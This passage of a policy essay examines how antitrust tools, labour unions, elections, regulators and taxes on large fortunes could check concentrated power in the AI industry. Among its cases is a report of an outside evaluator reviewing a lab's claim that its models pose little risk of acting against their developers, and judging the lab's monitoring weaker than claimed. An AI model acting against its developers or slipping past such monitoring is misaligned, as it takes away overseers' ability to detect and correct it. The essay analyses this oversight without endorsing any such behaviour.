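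Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the first very large platforms it designated as "gatekeepers" to give users continuous, real-time access to their own data free of charge. Users could therefore keep a rival service up to date while still using the old one, instead of relying on a downloaded file that is soon out of date. The act, adopted shortly before ChatGPT appeared, lists search engines and virtual assistants among the services it covers but has no separate category for chatbots.

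Chatbot users can already move some of their history. ChatGPT lets them download their conversations, and since 2025 Anthropic's Claude has let them paste in what another chatbot has stored about them. This saves them from explaining their job, family or writing style again. It does less to improve the new company's models, because one person's history is a tiny amount of training data. The old company can also keep its copy, along with whatever its models have learned from it.

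A phone number works equally well on any network, but a chat history's usefulness depends on what the new chatbot can do with it. People can also use several chatbots at once, which few do with phone networks. Switching may therefore already be easy for someone who asks occasional questions. It is probably harder for a company that has connected a model to its files, software and staff procedures, because downloading its conversations would not transfer that setup.

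### Which loop does each tool reach?

| Tool | Data loop | Revenue loop | Research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Weaker if the parts stop sharing data | Weaker if one part can no longer subsidize another | Weaker if it splits the chips and researchers |
| Compulsory licensing of models | Little effect | Weaker, since rivals can sell the same model | Weaker, since rivals can use the model in their own research |
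| Data sharing | Weaker while sharing continues | Weaker only if rivals win customers | Little effect |
| Limits on paying for defaults | Weaker, since rivals get more users | Weaker | Little effect |
| Portability | Slightly weaker, through future use | Weaker if customers leave | Little effect |

Data portability leaves a leader's computing power intact at first, but it could reduce the leader's advantage later. Suppose one AI company has five times the revenue and five times the chips of its rival, and easier switching moves a tenth of the leader's revenue to the rival. The leader would then have three times the rival's revenue and, if both spend the same share of revenue on chips, would buy three times as many new ones. With the 30 percent annual depreciation that Albrecht considers plausible, old chips keep about a third of their value after three years, so the leader's overall advantage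 in chips would soon move toward three to one.

A chatbot portability rule can narrow the gap in computing power only if revenue from AI customers pays for the chips. Google can also use profits from search advertising, which wouldn't fall if people moved their chat histories. Limits on payments for default placement, or a break-up, might therefore do more to narrow the gap.

### Scale and racing

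Breaking up a leading company could make its products worse. Vaheesan, who favors a break-up, accepts that Google won its users by building a better search engine. More data still improves Google's results. Sharing data preserves much of this benefit, because Google can keep using every click it passes on to Bing. Unlike data, chips can't be copied, so if a court split a company with 100,000 chips into two equal parts, each would need about twice as long to train the same model.

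Data sharing also has drawbacks. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that Google argued in its appeal that sharing could threaten users' privacy and hurt advertisers. The court had some of the same privacy concerns and barred competitors from selling the data or passing it on without permission. Such safeguards take time to design, which adds to the delay.

Stronger rivals might also race harder. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that race dynamics push companies to deploy AI before they have tested it adequately. A company with a year's lead could spend three months on extra tests and still be nine months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up a month behind. By narrowing the lead, antitrust could take away time that a careful leader would have spent on testing.

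A leader might use that time to entrench itself instead. The argument about racing also seems strongest against measures that create more companies at the frontier, such as splitting a leading laboratory or giving its newest model to its closest competitor. Portable chat histories and licenses for older models would spread the benefits of AI with little effect on the race.

### When one company slows alone

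A company could also choose to slow its own research. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* that Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Anthropic's other research will continue during the delay. Using a model, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher.

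A full stop would set the company back further. If it had an eight-week lead and paused for six weeks, it would have two weeks left, and some of its customers and investors might leave for a less cautious rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing.

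A rule for every company would avoid that problem. Amodei proposes that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This damping tool directly targets the research loop, which data sharing and portability barely affect. It would slow how fast the leading company's advantage could compound, though it would not change which company was ahead. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

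Lifland's group projects that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The effect is limited because companies would continue their research with their previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. A delay of 126 days is about a fifteenth of the time the Google search case took from filing to final judgment.

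## What have unions, elections and oversight bodies corrected, and by what power?

Antitrust law restrains a powerful company mainly by protecting its competitors. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1952 that a company's workers, suppliers and customers often restrain it more than its competitors do, and he called this countervailing power. Steelworkers can form a union, for example, and a grocery chain can grow big enough to bargain with its soap suppliers. In a note to the reprint in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith admitted that he had carried the argument "somewhat to the extreme."

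Galbraith thought that countervailing power usually develops on its own. A company with few competitors makes unusually large profits, which gives the people who deal with it a reason to organize and something to win. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked 12-hour days and 72-hour weeks, and he thought the industry's power over them did more to create their union than the talents of the union's leaders. The strongest unions usually faced strong corporations, as in cars, steel and rubber, while farming, with its many small employers, had no important union. Farm workers did repeatedly try to organize in California, where, unusually, large farms had real power over them.

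This isn't always true, so the growth of AI companies won't necessarily produce its own opposition. Opponents also need to be able to withhold something that a company can't easily get elsewhere. Economists who later studied purchases of drugs and hospital services found that large buyers won discounts only where suppliers competed, since a buyer with one possible supplier can't threaten to leave.

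### What unions did to inequality

A union is a balancing loop whose goal is pay and conditions that its members consider fair. Members quickly notice a departure from that goal because it affects their own pay and working hours. The union responds by bargaining, and if that fails, its members can withhold their labor by striking. Correction can still be slow, because disputes over pay often wait until a contract expires, typically every three or four years.

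*Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) measures how much American unions have corrected inequality. The government's main labor survey didn't ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already declining, so the economists used opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, that asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. They collected about 980,000 responses from more than 500 surveys between 1936 and 1986, then added government data for later years.

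Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than those of similar nonunion households, and this advantage hardly changed over nine decades. It was larger for people with less education, who were especially likely to belong to unions from the 1940s to the 1960s. Farber and colleagues estimated what incomes would have been if union households had earned the same as similar nonunion ones. By this method, unions account for about a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient between 1936 and 1968, and their decline accounts for about a tenth of the rise since then.

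That estimate leaves out any effect on nonunion workers, and union members may have differed from other people in ways the polls didn't record. Farber and colleagues therefore looked for increases in membership that came from national policy rather than local conditions. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal right to organize, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions at firms with defense contracts. Both policies affected some states much more than others, and comparing those states suggests that an extra 10 percentage points of union membership cut the top tenth's share of income by 6.2 points and raised labor's share by 3.3 points.

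The Korean War is a check on this result. Defense money went to largely the same states as in World War II, but the government no longer required contractors to accept unions. The states that received more money saw no extra growth in union membership and no extra fall in inequality. Farber and colleagues still urge "extreme caution" in applying their estimates to other periods, since the New Deal and World War II changed so much else.

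Their history also weakens Galbraith's claim that countervailing power creates itself. Strikes had been more common since at least 1914 in the states where the two policies had the most effect, but those strikes generally failed. Workers had wanted unions for two decades before the federal government helped them succeed. The companies' power may explain why workers wanted to organize, but they needed a change in the law to build lasting unions.

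Unions also corrected income more than ownership. Suppose a group owns 40 percent of all capital, and capital's share of national income falls from 40 to 36.7 percent because more workers join unions. The group's income from capital drops from 16 to about 14.7 percent of national income, but it still owns 40 percent of capital. That share would change only if lower profits slowed the group's saving, or if unions used their political influence to raise taxes on it.

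### Bargaining over AI

SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 American actors, broadcasters and other performers, has fought several disputes over AI. Disagreement over AI contributed to the 2023 actors' strike, which lasted nearly four months. The union's video game performers went on strike in July 2024 after 18 months of negotiations, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*. In July 2025, 95 percent of those voting approved a new contract, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. The contract raised pay by about 15 percent immediately and required companies to get performers' consent before using digital replicas of them.

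This correction took about two and a half years from the start of talks to the vote. Under the delay limit described earlier, a correction that slow can succeed only if the advantage grows by less than about 40 percent a year.

SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film and television contract created a faster procedure for "synthetic performers," characters that generative AI creates without copying a particular actor. Producers agreed not to use one in a role that a union member could play unless it adds "significant additional value." They must notify the union, bargain with it and justify their choice. If the two sides disagree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what a human performer would have earned. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, estimates that the process would take about a month. The contract doesn't define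 "significant additional value," so the union's power to correct producers through this procedure depends heavily on arbitrators.

Observers had expected the union to make a simpler demand, that studios casting a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax," after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have been a damping tool, removing the savings from replacing actors without anyone having to judge each case. Studio sources told TheWrap that they wouldn't consider it while their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

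Suppose a role pays $100,000 and a synthetic performer costs $10,000. With the Tilly Tax, the producer would pay $110,000 to use the synthetic performer and have no financial reason to replace the actor. Under the actual contract, if arbitrators award $150,000 whenever the union wins, replacing the actor saves money on average unless the union wins at least 60 percent of cases. Meadows considered damping usually more powerful than correction, but the employers refused the tax, a form of damping, and accepted arbitration, a form of correction.

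Both contracts also limit the use of digital replicas during strikes. Video game performers can suspend their consent for new replica material during a strike. The film and television contract forbids producers from using a performer's digital replica as a replacement during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Without such rules, employers could keep using a striking actor's replica. The rules preserve labor leverage that the technology would otherwise reduce, but performers needed some leverage to win them.

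The new film and television contract lasts four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) explains that the studios wanted the extra year for stability and that the union agreed only in return for other gains. The union must therefore wait a year longer to renegotiate terms that AI may have made obsolete. Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that about 19 percent of eligible members voted, and more than 90 percent of them approved the contract. The low turnout may reflect a calm negotiation in which a strike never seemed likely.

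### Extending the vote

Elections are meant to keep a government close to what voters want. Voters learn through the news and their own experience when it has strayed, and respond by electing someone else. In the United States, they must wait up to two years to replace a member of the House of Representatives, four to replace a president and six to replace a senator. Their power doesn't depend directly on their work, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an employer's.

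In 1981, the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard explained why extending the vote to poorer people should increase redistribution. Suppose the average income is $60,000 and the voter in the middle earns $45,000. A 10 percent tax on everyone's income, with the revenue shared equally, costs that voter $4,500 and returns $6,000. If poorer people gain the vote, the new voter in the middle earns less, gains more from the tax, and might support a higher one.

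New voters have often changed what governments spend on. Grant Miller found in 2008 that local public health spending rose sharply after American women won the vote, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests that had kept Black people in southern states from registering. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington reported in 2014 that, after that, turnout and state funding rose more in counties with larger Black populations than in similar counties in states that had not used the tests.

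The effect on large fortunes is less clear. Daron Acemoglu and three other economists found in 2015 that democracy substantially raised tax revenue as a share of national income but had no consistent effect on inequality. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000 and found little evidence that extending the vote raised top rates, but strong evidence that mass mobilization for war did. They argue that when governments sent ordinary people to fight, taxing the rich more seemed fair. On this account, some of the most important inheritance taxes came as much from the state's need for soldiers, a form of labor leverage, as from the vote.

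### Whose preferences does policy follow?

Even when everyone can vote, governments may respond to some people more than others. Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in 2014 with 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Middle-income people's preferences seemed to matter when considered alone, but had almost no independent influence once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of interest groups and people richer than 90 percent of the population. The government adopted about 18 percent of changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and 45 percent of those that four-fifths supported.

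Other researchers doubt that this shows rule by the rich. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the two groups' opinions were too similar for the statistical method to separate their influence reliably. In 2017, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, affluent people got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large.

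Middle-income people therefore often get what they want, perhaps because richer people want it too. That is a weak safeguard if AI makes the two groups' interests diverge, for example over taxes on capital. We can learn little about billionaires from this dispute, because the affluent people in the data had household incomes of roughly $146,000 a year. The data also end in 2002, before the creation of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

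### The 2026 midterms

The AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But by October 2026, it was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter. In November, it lost its biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups favoring AI safety did well.

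These results are weak evidence that voters corrected the industry's influence. Democrats won by wide margins nationally, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but Reuters reported that a backlash against the AI build-out helped decide the elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But those voters might have chosen the same party without the issue.

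The industry's opponents also spent more. Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by safety and populist groups and $27.9 million by the industry's side, so the election doesn't show that voters can defeat the better-funded side. It does show that political money can be raised against the industry as well as for it, as Galbraith would have expected, though super PACs on either side depend on people with money to give.

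Local ballot measures provide clearer evidence because voters were deciding about the industry itself. Across 10 states, 40 of 41 measures on data centers went against the industry. These measures can restrict construction locally, but a company may be able to build elsewhere, and moving a data center doesn't change who owns it. Voters also didn't always choose to restrain concentrated wealth in 2026, since Californians rejected the billionaire tax.

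The larger effect could come through Congress. Hashim expects lawmakers to pass a bill in early 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. Even then, the law would come more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

### Oversight bodies that can compel

Oversight bodies try to make organizations follow rules. They detect breaches through complaints, inspections and company records, but what they can do about them depends on their legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, can write binding rules, judge cases itself and sue in federal court. Data protection authorities in the European Union can order a company to stop using personal data and fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual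 revenue.

Oversight bodies can act quickly when they don't have to win a long court case first. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it about a month later after explaining more clearly how it used personal data and letting people object to that use.

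The Italian case corrected a privacy problem, but OpenAI kept its market position. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that data protection law is poorly suited to challenging concentrated power because it treats harms mainly as violations of individual rights. An authority could resolve every complaint while the company's influence kept growing, because limiting that influence was not its job. The paper also argues that AI regulation tends to focus on how companies use finished systems, when the main design choices are already hard to reverse.

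### Oversight bodies that can only report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has no power to fine a company or stop a release. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

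Anthropic gave METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review took about three months, far less than a typical antitrust case, but it relied on Anthropic's cooperation. METR could publish its criticism but couldn't order Anthropic to improve its monitoring.

A report can still matter if someone else acts on it. Customers might choose another company, or legislators might demand better safeguards. If Congress required approval for powerful models, a review like METR's could help a regulator decide whether to allow a release. Until then, METR can detect problems but can't guarantee that anyone will act on them.

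### Who can dismiss a regulator?

A regulator's power to compel is less useful if the people it might investigate can have its leaders removed. The 1914 law that created the FTC let the president dismiss commissioners only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

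The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of similar commissions probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that agencies exercise the president's executive power when they write rules for private companies, judge cases or sue, so the president must be able to remove their leaders. But on the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the institution's distinct history.

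Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner in the case, argues that independence lets agencies base decisions on the facts and the public's interest. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, replies that every agency must belong to one of the three branches of government, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. Giving an elected president more control could make agencies respond faster to voters, but it could also make capture easier, because a company that persuaded the president would no longer have to worry about commissioners with secure jobs.

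Congress could respond by taking powers away from the agencies or by requiring major decisions to have the support of some minority-party commissioners. The second option would limit presidential control but make action slower and easier to block. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto any law reducing the agencies' powers.

The decision could also weaken unions. The National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and hears complaints against employers, has nearly the same legal protections as the FTC had. President Trump had already dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox. If the ruling extends to the board, as seems likely, workers' right to organize will depend more on who is president. That matters because American unions grew most when the federal government supported them.

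### Which loops depend on labor leverage?

A strike depends directly on labor leverage, because it fails if the employer can manage without the strikers. Elections depend on it indirectly, because unions campaign for candidates and lobby for redistributive taxes, and because governments have had more reason to satisfy voters whose taxes and military service they needed. Regulators can act without withholding labor, but they need a government willing to pass and enforce the law.

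| Correction loop | What it can withhold or compel | Example of its delay | What its power rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Labor | About two and a half years from first talks to a new video game contract | Labor leverage, directly |
| Arbitration under a union contract | Damages | About a month, by the actors' union's estimate | Labor leverage to win the contract, then law to enforce it |
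| Election | Public office | Two to six years between federal elections for the same office | Votes, with labor leverage indirectly |
| Local ballot measure | Permission to build | Until the next ballot | Votes and law |
| Competition authority | Changes in conduct, fines or a break-up | More than five years in the Google search case | Law, and a government willing to enforce it |
| Data protection authority | Fines or an order to stop using data | Four months from ChatGPT's release to the Italian order | Law, and a government willing to enforce it |
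| Outside evaluator such as METR | Its endorsement, but it cannot compel anything | About three months for the Anthropic review | Access granted by the company, and other people's willingness to act |

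## Who enacts the taxes and break-ups, and who keeps them in force?

A tax slows the growth of a fortune only while legislators keep it in law, inspectors collect it and judges uphold it. Congress passed an income tax in 1894, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1895, and the United States had no general income tax again until 1913, after a constitutional amendment. A break-up also needs a government willing to sue and a court willing to order it. Damping depends on elections, courts and organized groups, which are correction loops. If a society's correction loops are too weak to restrain rich people, they may also be too weak to tax them, so the society can't simply choose damping instead.

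Meadows recognized this danger, warning that rich people who buy the government can use it to increase their advantage. She ranks the two approaches by what they achieve once they are in place, without considering the effort needed to enact and maintain them.

Damping might in turn protect correction, because smaller fortunes leave less money for capture. Suppose the owner of the $100 million fortune would spend 1 percent of it on an election. After 30 years, that 1 percent would be $4.3 million if the fortune grew at 5 percent a year, but $2.4 million if a tax cut growth to 3 percent. After one year the two sums would differ by only 2 percent, so this protection takes decades to build up.

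### Why governments have taxed the rich

Extending the vote did little to raise top inheritance tax rates, and the same seems true of income tax. *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of Scheve and Stasavage's 2016 book, compares the top rates of both taxes in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. All 20 eventually gave every man the vote, but those that did so earlier were not generally quicker to tax the rich heavily, and some of them never did.

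High inequality rarely prompted governments to act either. Scheve and Stasavage found only very weak evidence that governments respond to it by raising taxes on the rich, so a society can't count on these taxes when it needs them. They did find that inequality tended to be lower after periods of high top tax rates, which fits Meadows's view of what damping can do.

War made far more difference. In countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. In the other countries, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel cites this comparison from the book in his review, *Taxation as Compensation*.

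Scheve and Stasavage (2015) argue in *Taxing the Rich* that taxing the rich seemed fair when ordinary people had to fight. The case for these taxes was stronger because owners of capital also profited from wartime demand. The book quotes David Lloyd George, then in charge of Britain's finances, who said in 1914 that while millions were volunteering to risk their lives, men who couldn't volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions." Scheve and Stasavage also classified the arguments about fair taxation in Britain's Parliament. Arguments that taxes should compensate for other unequal treatment by the state rose from under 6 percent of the total before the war to 62 percent once it had begun.

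Hemel isn't convinced that arguments about fairness led to higher taxes on the rich. If young men were risking their lives, he points out, fairness would seem to require more from everyone at home, not only from the rich. He suggests that poorer people won because they had a stronger bargaining position. The state needed soldiers and rich people couldn't supply enough of them, so poorer people could demand more in return for serving. Politicians may then have described the bargain as fair.

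Neither explanation accounts well for what happened afterward. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90 percent for about a decade after the Korean War armistice, then fell to 70 percent just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam. Hemel admits that his account explains this no better than theirs does. The choice between the two explanations still matters, because campaigners can look for a better argument in peacetime but can't easily create a shortage of soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage doubt the conditions will return, since precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary.

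Some of the best evidence that damping protects correction comes from the same wars. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) examined up to 18 countries from the late 19th century to the 2010s, along with U.S. Senate votes on tax bills between 1913 and 2008. It found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This suggests that a country that lets income become very concentrated may find it harder to tax the rich, even when most people have an unusually strong case for doing so.

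Making rich people poorer does not always make them easier to tax. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that countries whose capital the wars had badly damaged raised their top tax rates much less than other countries that fought. He argues that their politicians wanted owners to rebuild and feared that high taxes would stop them. A government that depends on private investment may hold back from taxing the rich even if no one has bought influence over it.

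Money in politics also can't explain every tax cut. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, although private money had a much smaller role in their politics than in America's. Scheve and Stasavage accept that lobbying protects some American tax breaks, such as the one for hedge fund managers, but they think high rates fell mainly because the wartime arguments for them had faded. Government didn't shrink as the top rates came down. In the countries they studied, tax revenue rose from an average of 20 percent of national output in 1950 to 43 percent by the end of the century.

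### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth sponsored by a health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West. The union expected California to lose about $100 billion in federal healthcare funding over five years. Most of the tax revenue would have gone toward replacing that funding, and a tenth toward education and food assistance.

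California's proposed wealth tax lost by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the November 9 count, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). By November 20, ABC News put the "no" vote at 52 percent. Voters approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. It had 54 percent in an early count, but its lead had shrunk to 2.6 points with about 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

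Hwang puts spending against the tax at $378 million, more than 10 times what its supporters spent. One committee, Building a Better California, raised over $333 million to defeat Proposition 40 and support measures that would cancel it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave nearly a third of that. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires also put $159 million behind Proposition 42. These totals probably overlap because the committee worked on both measures. Shortly before the election, Poston (2026) calculated in *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort* that the fight over the tax accounted for nearly half of all spending on the state's ballot measures.

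The opponents weren't all billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who supports a national minimum tax, said the state tax would put California at a disadvantage. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association worried about how the state would divide the revenue and what would happen to its budget if many rich taxpayers left. Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association also argued that a one-time tax couldn't solve a continuing budget problem. In June, the union backing the tax offered to lower the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still considered it fundamentally flawed, and the talks failed.

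Unions were divided over the tax. The teachers' association opposed Proposition 40, the tax that the health workers wanted, while firefighters' and police unions backed Proposition 42 to protect pensions and retirement accounts from future taxes. A health worker whose hospital was losing federal money had more to gain from Proposition 40 than a firefighter worried about a pension did. Organized labor is therefore not a single correction loop that always pushes for damping.

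The warning that billionaires would leave was credible because Brin and Google's other co-founder, Larry Page, had already begun cutting ties with California. The state's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, so they could threaten to reduce its revenue by leaving. This gave them a way to influence Newsom and the teachers without relying on advertising. A national tax would weaken the threat, since leaving the United States is much harder than leaving California.

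### Did money decide the result?

Opposing the tax was a good investment for the billionaires who would have paid it. If the tax would have raised $100 billion, spending $378 million against it was worthwhile for them as a group as long as that reduced the measure's chance of passing by at least about 0.4 percentage points. If it would have raised $40 billion, the lower estimate, the spending had to reduce that chance by about one point. Divided among about 39 million Californians, $100 billion in revenue is only about $2,600 each, so no one who stood to benefit had a reason to pay for a statewide campaign alone.

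A tax on large fortunes therefore provokes the capture it is meant to prevent, and modest damping would hardly reduce the money available for political spending. Even if a tax had taken half of the $10 billion Brin's stake earned in three years, he would have had enough left to give $100 million 50 times. Damping might still protect local elections or smaller campaigns, where a few million dollars matter and fewer people can afford to spend that much.

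None of this proves that the spending changed the outcome. Baig (2026), in *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays*, blames the defeat on a campaign that stoked economic fears and confused people. The "no" side was only a few points ahead, so the campaign wouldn't have needed to persuade many voters. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the result as part of Californians' long record of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box.

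Other votes on taxing the rich, in California and elsewhere, offer a rough comparison.

| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | Extra 1.75% tax on income above $2 million, for climate programs | Rejected |
| Massachusetts, 2022 | Extra 4% tax on income above $1 million | Approved |
| California, 2026 | One-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Rejected |
| California, 2026 | Ban on new taxes on financial assets and other personal property | Approved |
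| California, 2026 | Indefinite extension of a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000 | Approved |
| Washington, 2026 | Keeping a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million | Approved |
| Colorado, 2026 | Graduated income tax, reaching 8.4% on income above $1 million | Approved |

Voters approved four of the five taxes on high incomes. The other failed even though the ride-hailing company Lyft and a coalition that included labor groups spent millions of dollars supporting it (CalMatters, 2022). KQED attributed that defeat to the measure's complexity and to divisions among Democrats, who were divided again in 2026. Auxier (2022) concluded in *Lessons From the 2022 State Ballot Measures* that voters are open to both tax increases and tax cuts, but that the details matter.

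Californians may find it fairer to tax income than wealth. But opponents also spent far more against the wealth tax than anyone spent on the Washington and Colorado measures, so we can't separate the effect of the spending from the effect of the proposal in these votes. Donors have the most reason to spend when a tax threatens them and looks likely to pass.

Exit polling suggests that many people who would never have owed the tax had doubts about it. Only about half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported it, and roughly 7 in 10 voters aged 65 or older opposed it. Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician, told the Associated Press that he would like billionaires to have less money but didn't believe "taxing them out of existence is going to work." He may have gotten that view from advertising, or he may have reached it on his own.

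### What the vote says about damping

Proposition 40 would have been a poor test of damping even if it had passed, because a one-time levy doesn't slow a fortune's growth. After thirty years, the levy would have left a fortune 5 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, while a 1 percent annual tax would have left it 26 percent smaller. The levy would also have done little to change who controls companies. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, said he would stay in California for eight years and made a deal with his company, Meta, to help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake.

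Proposition 42 matters more for damping because it also bans annual taxes on wealth. Voters therefore kept a tax that slows the growth of fortunes built from high salaries, but banned one that could have reached founders who keep their shares and pay little income tax. According to Yu and colleagues, the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expects the ban to make it harder for lawmakers to raise taxes and says it might reduce state revenue by an amount the office couldn't estimate.

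Billionaires used part of their fortunes to win a rule that protects the rest, which looks like the loop from wealth to policy and back. Yet they won it in a public vote, with the support of a Democratic governor and two large unions, and opponents could make their case. If every such result counted as capture, the idea would be impossible to test. A better test would be whether otherwise similar voters who saw less of the advertising voted differently.

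Rich people might also accept a tax because they fear a harsher one. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, Amodei warned billionaires that if they don't support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." In April, OpenAI proposed taxes on returns from AI and on automated labor. But California's billionaires defeated the tax they disliked without accepting another, which makes Amodei's warning less persuasive there, at least until the next attempt.

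### How hard is each tool to undo?

A legislature can usually repeal a tax with an ordinary majority, and the tax's opponents can try again after every election. If each new legislature, elected every two years, has a one-in-ten chance of repealing a tax, the tax has about a 35 percent chance of lasting 20 years. An inheritance tax that a family would first owe in year 30 has only about a 21 percent chance of still being in force by then. An annual tax would at least have slowed the fortune's growth in the meantime, so a society that expects damping to be short-lived should prefer taxes that take effect early.

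Temporary taxes can also become permanent. ABC7 News' *Election 2012* (2012) reported that Californians had approved seven years of higher taxes on earnings above $250,000. In 2026, they indefinitely extended a tax that grew out of that measure, though its threshold had risen over time. The money went to schools, which gave teachers and parents a reason to defend the tax. Proposition 40 would have created a weaker group of defenders, because its tax was a one-time payment that could not be renewed.

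A completed break-up is harder to undo than a tax because it doesn't need a majority to defend it every two years. Once separate companies have their own managers, offices and shareholders, a new government can't put them back together by repealing a law, though they can still merge. Bell's break-up in 1984 created seven regional telephone companies. By the end of 2006, one of them had bought three of the others as well as AT&T, their former parent, whose name it took. Each purchase needed regulators to let it through, so the break-up still depended on later officials being willing to block mergers.

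Constitutional rules are usually harder to change than ordinary laws, and they can protect either side. Massachusetts put its 2022 tax on high incomes into the state constitution, so two successive legislatures and then the voters would have to approve its repeal. Similarly, only another ballot measure can undo California's ban. Rules that are hard to reverse favor whoever wins first, which is a risk for people who want damping if rich people can more easily pay for early campaigns.

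The health workers' union plans to propose another tax in 2028 if the legislature doesn't find a way to fund healthcare. It will then have to persuade voters to lift the ban as well as pass the tax. Its opponents created that obstacle with one narrow victory, and the fortunes of those who funded their campaign will have had two more years to grow.

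## What happens to both approaches if workers are no longer needed?

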